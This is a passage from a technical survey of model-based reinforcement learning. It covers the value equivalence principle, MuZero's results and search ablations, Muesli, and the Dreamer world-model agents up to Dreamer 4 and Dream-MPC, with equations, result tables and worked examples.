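A world model that can't reproduce the next screen may still be good enough for planning if it leads to the right values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. They start from the Bellman operator, written T_π, which takes a value function v and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

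$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

where the tilde marks the operator computed with the model. The two have to agree on these updates and on nothing else.

Suppose a robot opens a door that leads, with equal chance, to a room worth 0 or a room worth 1. A model that always predicts a third room, worth 0.5, is always wrong about what lies behind the door. It still gives the right average value, so it is value equivalent for that value function. Under a second value function, the third room is worth 0.2 and the other two keep their values. The model then gives 0.2 when the right average is 0.5, so it is not value equivalent for the second function.

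Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The more policies and functions a model has to satisfy, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. In a world with five states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 40 free numbers. If the policies together cover both actions in every state, then k independent value functions leave at most 10 × (5 − k) of them free. That is 30 for two functions, 20 for three and none for five.

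They also prove that a model fitted to predict the next state can fail to be value-equivalent even when a value-equivalent model is available, because the fit uses limited capacity on details that don't matter for the task. In experiments on three small tasks (crossing four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole), value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, and the gap was largest when the models had little capacity.

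These experiments support the principle, but they don't show that MuZero works this way. Grimm and colleagues offer that reading as a conjecture that ignores many details, and suggest that MuZero may owe its strength to learning from many policies and functions at once. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), strengthened the link between MuZero and the principle. As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?*, a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in a stricter form of value equivalence, so reducing the loss limits that error. In their tests, He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's model predicts values less accurately for policies unlike those that collected its data.

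The principle can also fail when the model makes random predictions, as some later versions of MuZero do. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wrong model can then get a lower loss than the right one. In the door example, a faithful model picks one of the two real rooms at random. MuZero's loss compares the value of the room the model picked with the value of the room the robot found. These values differ by 1 half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts the fictional third room is off by 0.5 every time, so its squared error is only 0.25.

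They correct for this by drawing several predictions from the model, estimating how much their values vary, and subtracting that estimate from the loss. Even then, the loss constrains only the average value across the possible next states, so they recommend training the value function separately on real states. They also prove that a deterministic model is enough for correct values one step ahead, even in a stochastic environment. This supports MuZero's original design, but the proof covers only one step, while a search chains many. In their experiments, stochastic models still did better in some environments.

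### The results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it was slightly stronger, although its network did less computation for each state in the tree. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move. Training for each board game used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 16 to update the network.

Atari scores are usually given as a percentage, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.72, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864, which comes to about 3,000%. Across 57 games, the medians were:

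| Agent | Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2041% |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1921% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |

R2D2 and LASER, the best earlier agents at the two scales, are both model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games. The median does not reflect its complete failures on some games. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris.

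Reanalyze is a version of MuZero for when data is scarce. It searches old positions again with the latest network, which gives better policy targets without any new play, so the search acts as background planning. These fresh targets are used in 80% of the updates. Schrittwieser and colleagues also sampled each stored state 20 times as often, reduced the weight of the value loss to a quarter and shortened the value target from ten steps to five. The gain over LASER therefore can't be attributed to the repeated searches alone.

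### What the successors changed

Later systems kept the three functions and the tree search but changed almost everything else. Many add a loss on the hidden state itself. In UniZero, a 2024 successor, one term trains the model to predict the hidden state that its encoder computes from the real next observation. Again, no gradient flows into the target. This loss lets the model learn even when rewards are rare, but it removes the freedom over the hidden state that pure value equivalence allows.

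*UniZero* (2024) also uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, as its world model, and it clearly outperformed several baselines on a benchmark that tests long-term memory. But a single UniZero model does badly on many games at once. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a UniZero model on eight Atari games. It mastered Pong, but its scores on Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed, while many of its units stopped responding and its hidden states grew uncontrollably large. Their replacement for UniZero, ScaleZero, sends different inputs through different sub-networks so that the games interfere less with each other.

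They then tested one ScaleZero model on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps per game:

| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one model per game | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero, one model for all | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero, one model for all | 39% | 16% |

ScaleZero's higher mean comes from large gains on a few games. Its median score was no better than that of the shared UniZero model and worse than that of separate models. These scores are far below MuZero's 2041%, but MuZero had about 50,000 times as much experience of each game.

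The EfficientZero systems are designed to learn from little data. According to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), EfficientZero V2 extended the approach to continuous actions such as joint movements, made planning more efficient and improved the value targets. Those targets come partly from the search, so errors in the model can make them less accurate early in training. The paper's own system builds on V2 and represents a scene as a set of objects.

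*Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI systems with people learning new games, still used V2 as its model-based agent. To get it to work, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for each pairing of a game and a group of players, and started the agent on simplified levels so that its world model could learn the basic dynamics first.

Other work has tried to reduce the computation that search requires. Gumbel MuZero (2022) changed how the search improves the policy, and He and colleagues cite its strong results in Go with only two or four simulations per move. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand many branches of the tree in parallel, where MuZero adds one state at a time. This cut planning time up to elevenfold, though only on small tasks.

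Two recent projects do without some of the parts that engineers designed. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a machine to find the learning rule, including what the agent should predict. Their rule, Disco57, beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari, scoring 13.86 according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score averages the middle half of the results, so it isn't comparable with MuZero's median. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) keeps a hand-written rule but removes the tree search from training, and its programs learn board games from one-step value updates alone.

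## What the search adds to MuZero

MuZero's search has three uses. It chooses moves when the trained program plays, it chooses moves in the games stored for training, and it supplies the policy's training targets. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups removed some of these uses, or replaced the search with something simpler, and measured the loss in performance.

### The first tests

In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search from MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same, but replaced the policy and value outputs with a single output for the value of each action, trained with R2D2's Q-learning loss. This program matched R2D2's final score, so the implementation was sound, but it learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score than MuZero. They suspect that the search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's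 targets. The test changed the loss, the outputs and how the program chose its moves at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

They also varied the number of simulations per move during training, then evaluated every version with 50. Training with six was enough to learn an effective policy in Ms. Pacman, even though six simulations cannot try all eight possible actions. Training with more simulations raised the score considerably.

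More search during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. It had trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but its strength kept growing up to 10 seconds per move, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Across the Atari games, its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then stayed flat, declining a little in the longest searches. It did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's choice.

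Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari plateau may occur because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, or because the policy network has already learned most of what search could add. If the first explanation is right, replacing the model with the real simulator should raise scores a lot.

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator during search in seven trained agents, only two of which played Atari games. The median gain was about 2 percentage points with 25, 125 or 625 simulations, so model error was not the main limit on most of these tasks. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Some of that gain came from information MuZero did not have, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible and MuZero cannot tell this from the few frames it sees.

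### Switching off one use at a time

Hamrick and colleagues' main experiment compared five versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Three were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a small maze game with randomly generated mazes. Two were board or puzzle games, Go on a 9-by-9 board and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can be impossible to undo. The other three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

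| Search supplies policy targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses moves at play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The version in the first row still uses the learned model to look one move ahead when it computes its targets, though its model trains to predict only one step instead of five. The 46.7% therefore includes some benefit from the model.

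Most of the gain from deeper search came during training, and search at play added the last 10 points. The medians hide large differences between tasks. The table below rounds the scores to whole percentages and starts with the tasks that lost most without search at play:

| Task | Both, no search at play | Targets only | Training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 56% | 49% | 35% |
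| Humanoid | 88% | 77% | 86% |
| Sokoban | 88% | 69% | 0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 93% | 46% | 58% |
| Cheetah | 95% | 89% | 76% |
| Minipacman | 97% | 68% | 105% |
| Hero | 100% | 92% | 109% |

In Sokoban, using search to choose training moves helped only if search also supplied the training targets. The reverse was true in Acrobot, where the version that used search only for targets learned nothing. That version did earn reward on Acrobot when Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict observations, so its failure was partly due to what the model had learned. Adding this prediction loss didn't change the overall pattern on the five tasks where they tried it.

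On six of the eight tasks, a network trained with search lost at most about 12% of its score when it played without search. The loss was much larger on Acrobot and Go. The Go program won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, with search and 40% without it. Good play on tasks like the other six is therefore weak evidence that a network is searching internally.

The benefit of search during play also depends on the task and the stage of training. In 2023, He and colleagues trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, it scored substantially higher with search than with its policy network alone. They suggest that Hamrick and colleagues found smaller gains because the policies in that earlier study may already have been close to optimal, leaving search little to improve.

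### How deep the search needs to go

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether training needs a deep search by limiting the tree to one, two, three or five moves, or leaving it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They then evaluated each policy without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks, and two moves gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in those two games, as well as in Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but made the policy worse in Minipacman.

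They also simplified the selection mechanism by using MuZero's score formula only for the first move and sampling all later moves from the policy. Performance appeared to drop only in Go. An engineer could run this simpler planner as a batch of parallel rollouts, without building a tree.

The number of simulations during training mattered more. Scores rose on every task as this number increased, but on many tasks they fell again when it became too large. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well with two simulations per move, although this experiment used a modified policy target designed for small searches.

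### Why breadth-first search failed

Hamrick and colleagues then took trained agents and replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the policy prior, passes the highest value it finds back up the tree and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the real simulator replaced the learned model.

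With the simulator, every imagined state is correct, so the error has to come from the value function. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate the result of each. Choosing the action with the highest value after those simulations was substantially worse than following the policy without searching.

Hamrick and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the value function and the policy prior. The value function learns from states that MuZero reached in its own games. An action that the policy almost never takes leads to states that are rare in the training data, so its estimated value can be badly wrong. Breadth-first search evaluates all of these actions and picks whichever has the highest estimate.

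For example, suppose the right move in a Sokoban position is worth 0.8, and the value function estimates this accurately because the policy nearly always makes that move. The other four moves are worth 0.3, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, so each has an 11% chance of being estimated above 0.8. If the errors are independent, the planner chooses a wrong move about 36% of the time and gets through ten such positions without a mistake only about 1% of the time.

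MuZero's own search avoids this by rarely trying those moves. If the policy gives the right move a prior of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, then after 25 simulations an untried move scores 1.25 × 0.01 × √25, or about 0.06 (leaving out the rescaling of values). The search keeps choosing the move worth 0.8 and never uses the bad estimates.

Breadth-first search ignores the prior, but it also combines values differently from MuZero's search, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. Still, a result in Minipacman supports the explanation. MuZero's ordinary search with the perfect simulator also began to do worse at 3,125 simulations. A search that long tries even unlikely actions, and so reaches states where the value function is unreliable.

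MuZero trains its policy and value function together, on the same games and with the same loss, but they fit each other only in situations the policy tends to reach. Joint training did not make the value function safe to use with a different planner.

### The model is also unreliable off the policy's path

He et al. found the same weakness in the world model. They compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicts for a sequence of actions with the total reward in the real environment. For the policy that collected the training data, the predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and less accurate over longer ones. They then tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error.

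A planner is supposed to find behaviour better than the current policy, so its model has to evaluate policies the agent has not yet learned. He et al. used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a search using an early model could come across a better policy and still miss it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where they compared sequences of only five actions.

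They then tested search that relies on the model alone, replacing the value function with random play inside the model and giving every action the same prior. With the true dynamics, this search worked well in Cart Pole. With the learned model, it worked much less well in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

Putting the learned policy prior back helped a great deal. The search could then do better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true dynamics, but it still could not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole showed that the prior helped by keeping the search close to actions the policy already favoured, where the model's errors were smaller.

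In MuZero, the prior therefore not only saves time by directing the search towards good moves, as in AlphaZero, but also keeps the search away from places where the model is wrong. But this also prevents the search from finding strategies very different from the current policy. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's success may be due less to planning far beyond its policy than to the model giving it a richer way to represent values and policies.

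### What the visit counts compute

If the search mostly stays near the policy, it should be possible to describe how it changes the policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a formula for this. They show that the visit shares approximate the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Bigl[\,\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\Bigr], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

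Here y is a candidate policy, q(a) is the value the search found for action a, p is the policy prior, N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of actions. The first term favours actions with high values. The second penalises moving away from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when the two policies are equal. Each simulation goes to the action whose visit count, if increased slightly, would raise this objective fastest.

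The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The prior matters less as the number of simulations grows. In the earlier example with thirteen simulations, actions A and B had priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 0.6, and the search gave B 62% of the visits. With c = 1.25, the penalty weight λ is 0.30 and the exact solution gives B 60%. After 800 simulations, λ would be 0.044 and the exact solution would give B 93%.

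The approximation is poor when there are few simulations. After six, the search has tried A five times and B once, so B's visit share is only 17%, even though the search has already found a much higher value for B. The exact solution takes that value into account immediately and gives B 53%.

Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, using it to choose moves in play, to choose moves inside the tree and to set the policy's training targets. With five simulations per move on Ms. Pacman, their version learned faster than MuZero and reached a much higher score, mostly because of the better training targets. With 24 or more simulations, MuZero did about as well. At 50, the small remaining advantage came mostly from the changed choices inside the tree. Their version also did better with small searches on the running cheetah, where a short search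 can't cover all 30 options per step (six joints with five settings each).

Gumbel MuZero handles small budgets differently, by drawing a few different actions at random from the prior and dividing its simulations among them. In the example, with two simulations, MuZero would try only A, but Gumbel MuZero would try both A and B. This helps explain its strong play in Go on very small budgets.

Grill and colleagues' result also connects tree search to model-free methods such as Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), which also moves a policy towards actions with high values and penalises large changes. Once the values are known, a formula can therefore replace the selection mechanism, and the tree is needed only to supply the values.

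### Muesli: training without a tree

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) replaced MuZero's tree search with a one-step prediction. It trains a world model like MuZero's, which predicts rewards, values and policies up to five steps ahead. To estimate an action's advantage, it uses the model to predict the next reward, adds the discounted value of the state that follows, and subtracts the average value under the current policy.

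Muesli's policy loss has two parts. One is a standard policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. The other pulls the policy towards a target that multiplies each action's old probability by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Muesli first scales the advantages and cuts them off at −1 and 1, so however large the errors in them, the target can shift at most 46% of the probability from some actions to others. When it plays, Muesli samples from the policy network and doesn't use its model.

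On the 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game, Muesli's median score was 1,041%. An updated version of MuZero Reanalyze scored 1,047% with a similar network and the same share of replayed data. Both scores have a standard error of 40 points over two runs, so they are effectively tied. The 2019 version of MuZero Reanalyze scored 731%.

With a smaller network, Muesli beat a program that used tree search for both learning and acting. Limiting the depth of that program's search improved its score. Hessel and colleagues take this as a sign that the small model was not accurate enough for deep search.

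The model still mattered, even though Muesli looked only one step ahead. Muesli's score fell when Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict only one step, and fell further when they trained it over five steps but removed its policy predictions. Learning to predict several steps probably improves the features that the policy network shares with the model, which fits He and colleagues' suggestion that the model's main contribution is a better representation. A system can therefore benefit from a world model without using it to compare long plans.

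Go was again the exception. After training by self-play on a 9-by-9 board, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, which Hessel and colleagues believe was a first for a program trained by self-play alone without deep search. MuZero with 150 simulations per move was stronger. Giving the trained Muesli a tree search only for its evaluation games closed part of the gap. The search found good moves that the policy network had not learned to choose by itself.

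## Dreamer: a policy trained inside a world model

Muesli used its world model only during training, and only to look one step ahead. The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and others have developed since 2019, also act without searching, but they depend on the world model far more. The policy is trained inside the model on imagined rollouts of about 15 steps, whereas MBPO's rollouts are only one or a few steps long. Unlike the world models in MuZero and Muesli, Dreamer's is trained mainly by reconstructing the agent's observations.

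### The first Dreamer

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained the first version to control simulated robots from small camera images. Training repeats three stages:

1. The world model learns from stored sequences of images, actions and rewards. An encoder compresses each image, along with what came before it, into a compact state. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, without the next image, and a reward model predicts the reward. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the state, which pushes the state to keep the information the image contained.
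2. The world model stays fixed while the policy acts inside it for 15 steps, starting from the stored states. The policy and value function learn from these imagined rollouts.
3. The policy controls the robot for one episode, with some random noise in its actions, and the new experience joins the stored sequences.

Dreamer's parts learn during the same run but on different losses. Its imagined rollouts contain compact states instead of images, so it can run thousands of them in parallel.

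Dreamer's policy learns from gradients that pass through the world model. Every part is a neural network, so training can calculate how a small change in an action would change the next state, later rewards and the final value. It then adjusts the policy to raise the total of those rewards and the final value. MuZero can't do this because no gradient passes through its search.

### What the value function adds to a rollout

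A 15-step rollout contains no trace of a reward that arrives on step 16. The value function has to supply it, and Dreamer combines the two sources in a quantity called the λ-return:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,R^\lambda_{t+1}\bigr]$$

Here r_t is the predicted reward for the move from state s_t, v is the value function and γ is the discount. At the last state of the rollout, the λ-return is the value function's estimate. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, balances errors in the value function against errors in the world model. At λ = 0, each target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the value function. At λ = 1, it uses every remaining predicted reward in the rollout and the value function only at the end, so it depends more on the world model.

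Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor imagines three moves to the right from square 1. It reaches squares 2, 3 and 4 and collects no reward, because the reward lies one move further on. The value function is only partly trained, and gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 for squares 1 to 4. The λ-return for square 1 is a weighted average of three estimates. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the setting of λ in the first Dreamer, they are:

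| Moves before using the value function | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | 0.729 × 1 = 0.729 | 0.9025 |

The average is 0.69, close to the true value of 0.729. If the robot instead imagines going left three times, it stays on square 1 and the same calculation gives 0.15. The predicted rewards add up to zero in both cases, so training the policy on them alone would not favor either direction.

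The same rollout also gives the value function new targets of 0.79 for square 2 and 0.90 for square 3, where the old estimates were 0.3 and 0.5. One imagined walk has carried the accurate estimate for square 4 back to all three earlier squares.

Hafner and colleagues tested the value function's contribution by removing it, so that the policy learned only from predicted rewards. They also compared Dreamer with PlaNet, which uses the same world model but searches with it before each action. They found that both alternatives were short-sighted. Both succeeded on tasks such as making a two-legged robot walk, where quick reactions are enough, but not on tasks such as the acrobot and the hopper, where the reward for an action comes much later. With rollouts of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. Its performance also depended much less on the length of the rollout.

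Across the 20 tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. PlaNet averaged 332, and the best model-free agent, D4PG, needed 100 million steps to reach 786. Training took about three hours per million steps for Dreamer and eleven for PlaNet, because Dreamer did not search before each action.

### DreamerV3: one group of settings for 150 tasks

Reinforcement-learning systems usually need new settings for each kind of task. The third version of Dreamer uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the techniques that made this possible, most of which prevent one part of the system from passing unsuitable numbers to another.

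The policy, called the actor, trains on states that the world model predicts. When it plays, it receives states that the encoder computes from real observations. If these differ from the predicted states, the actor receives inputs unlike any it trained on, much as the corridor's value function did at position 4.3. The world model's training loss therefore includes a penalty for the difference between the encoder's distribution over states, q, and the predictor's, p.

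Training can reduce this penalty by improving the predictor or by making the encoder's states less informative. An encoder that gives the same state for every image would be perfectly predictable and useless. DreamerV3 guards against this by splitting the penalty in two and limiting both halves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\bar q \,\|\, p]\bigr) + 0.1\,\max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \bar p]\bigr)$$

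The first term trains the model to reconstruct observations and predict rewards and episode endings. A bar marks a distribution held fixed in that term, so the second term improves the predictor and the third makes the encoder's states easier to predict. The third has a tenth of the second's weight, so the predictor does most of the adjusting, a technique called KL balancing. The limit of 1, known as free bits, switches a penalty off once the two distributions are close enough, and training then concentrates on the first term.

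Earlier world models needed a different penalty strength for each kind of scene. The penalty had to be strong for detailed 3D scenes, so that the model discarded irrelevant detail, and weak for simple graphics, where a few pixels could matter. With KL balancing and free bits, one setting worked for both.

Another group of devices deals with scale, which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil handled in MBPO by normalising the model's targets. Hafner and colleagues avoid running statistics because they change during training, and the targets then change too. DreamerV3 instead compresses observations that come as lists of numbers with a fixed function:

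$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\log(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged, at 0.095. If a network predicts 0 when the target is 1,000, half the squared error is 500,000 on the original scale and 24 after symlog.

Rewards and returns are noisier, so DreamerV3 predicts probabilities over a fixed set of values, called bins, with wider gaps between larger values. If neighbouring bins are at 1.72 and 6.39 and the target value is 3, the lower bin gets a weight of 0.73 and the upper one 0.27, which makes their weighted average 3. This pair of weights is called a two-hot target. The loss compares only the probabilities, so a return in the millions produces gradients no larger than a return of 3. The probabilities can also represent a state that leads to either a very good or a very bad outcome, which a single bell curve cannot.

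At the start of training, a randomly initialised reward predictor can output large rewards that don't exist, which the value function would learn from and the actor would pursue. DreamerV3 therefore starts the output weights of the reward predictor and value function at zero, so both initially predict zero.

DreamerV3 trains its actor to maximise returns, estimated with the value function, plus a small fixed bonus for keeping its actions varied. If returns run into the thousands, the bonus has almost no effect and the actor stops exploring. DreamerV3 therefore normalises returns, dividing the actor's learning signal by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only if that range is greater than 1. In a game where the range is 1,000, an action that does 50 points better than expected counts as 0.05. If the agent has found no reward yet and the range is 0.01, dividing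 would magnify noise a hundredfold, so DreamerV3 leaves the signal unchanged.

Hafner and colleagues removed these devices one at a time on 14 tasks. Every device improved average performance. KL balancing and free bits mattered most, followed by return normalisation and two-hot targets. But each device was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, so an engineer working on a single task could easily conclude that most of them were unnecessary.

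### Reconstruction against reward and value

The same study tested which training signals the world model needs. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the gradients from reconstructing observations or those from predicting rewards and values, so that only the other kind shaped the model's states. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Similarly, in the 2019 results, a world model trained only to predict rewards was not good enough for the first Dreamer.

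A likely reason MuZero succeeded without reconstruction is that it had far more data. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues argued that predicting rewards should be enough with a large and varied dataset, but not with limited data or rare rewards. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, while DreamerV3 had 200 million. Capacity may matter too. Grimm and colleagues' value-equivalent models had their largest advantage when capacity was small, but DreamerV3's networks have up to 400 million parameters, so they probably have room to store details that don't affect the reward. The ablation may also exaggerate how much reconstruction matters in general, because the system's designers had tuned it with reconstruction switched on.

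### How well DreamerV3 works

With 200 million frames per game, DreamerV3 beat MuZero on Atari while using much less computation. It also became the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a series of easier lessons. It had to find 12 items in order and received a reward of 1 for each. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each on a single GPU. The researchers simplified the game by making blocks break faster than normal and letting the program craft items in a single action.

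On the low-data Atari benchmark, EfficientZero, which searches before each move, still had the best published score. Hafner and colleagues consider that comparison difficult because EfficientZero also resets game levels early. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found a clearer weakness in an independent test of DreamerV3, run with its designers' recommended settings on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On the four tasks with a humanoid or a dog-like robot, DreamerV3 scored between 1 and 47 out of 1,000 after a million steps. TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model before each action, scored between 344 and 933.

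### Dreamer 4: training in stages

All the parts of the earlier Dreamers learn at once, while the agent collects new experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained Dreamer 4 in stages on a fixed set of recordings, which contained 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did not play the game during training.

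The tokenizer is a network that learns to compress each video frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers, and to rebuild the frame from them. Removing random patches of the input during training makes the compressed frames more consistent. After training, the tokenizer's weights are frozen.

**Dynamics model.** A transformer learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It produces each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in four steps. During play inside the model, past frames also get a little noise, so that small mistakes in one predicted frame affect the next one less. The model can use the last 9.6 seconds of video.

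**Policy and reward.** Small output networks, called heads, learn to predict the player's next actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Learning to copy recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. The transformer keeps training on video prediction during this stage so that it doesn't lose that ability.

Imagination training freezes the transformer and uses reinforcement learning to adjust only the policy head and a new value head. The policy acts in rollouts that the model generates from recorded starting points, and both heads learn from λ-returns.

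The policy and the world model share one transformer, so the researchers had to keep the policy's information out of the world model. They added agent tokens, extra inputs that carry the current task and feed the policy and reward heads. These tokens receive the transformer's information about the video and actions, but no information passes from them to the rest of the transformer.

Without this rule, the model would have access to the task label and could learn to predict diamonds whenever the label was "mine a diamond", whatever the player did, because a diamond often does appear in those recordings. The policy would then earn imagined rewards for doing nothing useful. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task, and the policy learns from those. The video-prediction loss uses only the other half, an ordinary sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would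 predict success too often.

During imagination training, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the behaviour-cloned version, which Hafner and colleagues describe as keeping it within reasonable behaviour. The policy prior has a similar role in MuZero's search. Dreamer 4 needs this restraint more than MuZero does, because it can't test a strategy in the real game and discover that the model was wrong.

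The learning rule also uses only the sign of each action's advantage and ignores its size. This removes the need for DreamerV3's return normalisation and gives equal weight to tasks with small and large returns.

Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer instead of freezing it improved performance slightly. But this took more computation, and it required keeping the losses for video, reward and the cloned policy to preserve what the transformer had learned.

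### What imagination training gained

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes in new Minecraft worlds, starting with an empty inventory. They compared Dreamer 4 with behaviour cloning from scratch and with Gemma 3, a general vision-language model that they fine-tuned to play the game. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
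|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before imagination training | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Imagination training raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, and successful episodes took 13 minutes on average instead of 17. It made almost no difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained nearly every time. The agent found diamonds in seven episodes and the cloned policy in none, which shows that the agent can find them but gives only a rough idea of how often. Testing on 1,000 episodes also doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

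More of the gain in iron pickaxes came before any reinforcement learning. Starting the policy from the world model's transformer instead of from scratch raised success from 0.6% to 16.9%. The world model was therefore useful partly because it supplied features for the policy. He and colleagues suspected the same of MuZero, and the ablations of Muesli also suggest it.

Engineers also planned the order of the steps, and the policy learned to carry out each one. During the tests, a fixed list of 25 instructions gave the agent its current task, from mining 10 logs to mining a diamond. A version without task inputs, also cloned from the world model, made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes.

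People who played inside the world model completed 14 of 16 assigned tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. But the world model's memory is short, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. This probably hurts most on long crafting sequences, where the policy depends on what it is carrying.

### Adding a search at play

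Dreamer's world model and value function normally sit idle once training ends. Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC uses them to improve each action before the agent takes it. In their version for the first Dreamer, the planner works as follows:

1. The policy acts inside the world model for 15 steps to produce a sequence of actions, and the planner makes five slightly different copies. It also mixes in a tenth of the plan from the previous moment.
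2. The planner estimates the λ-return of each copy, calculates how it would change with each action, and adjusts the actions once in the direction that raises it.
3. The agent takes the first action of the best copy, and the planner starts again from the next observation.

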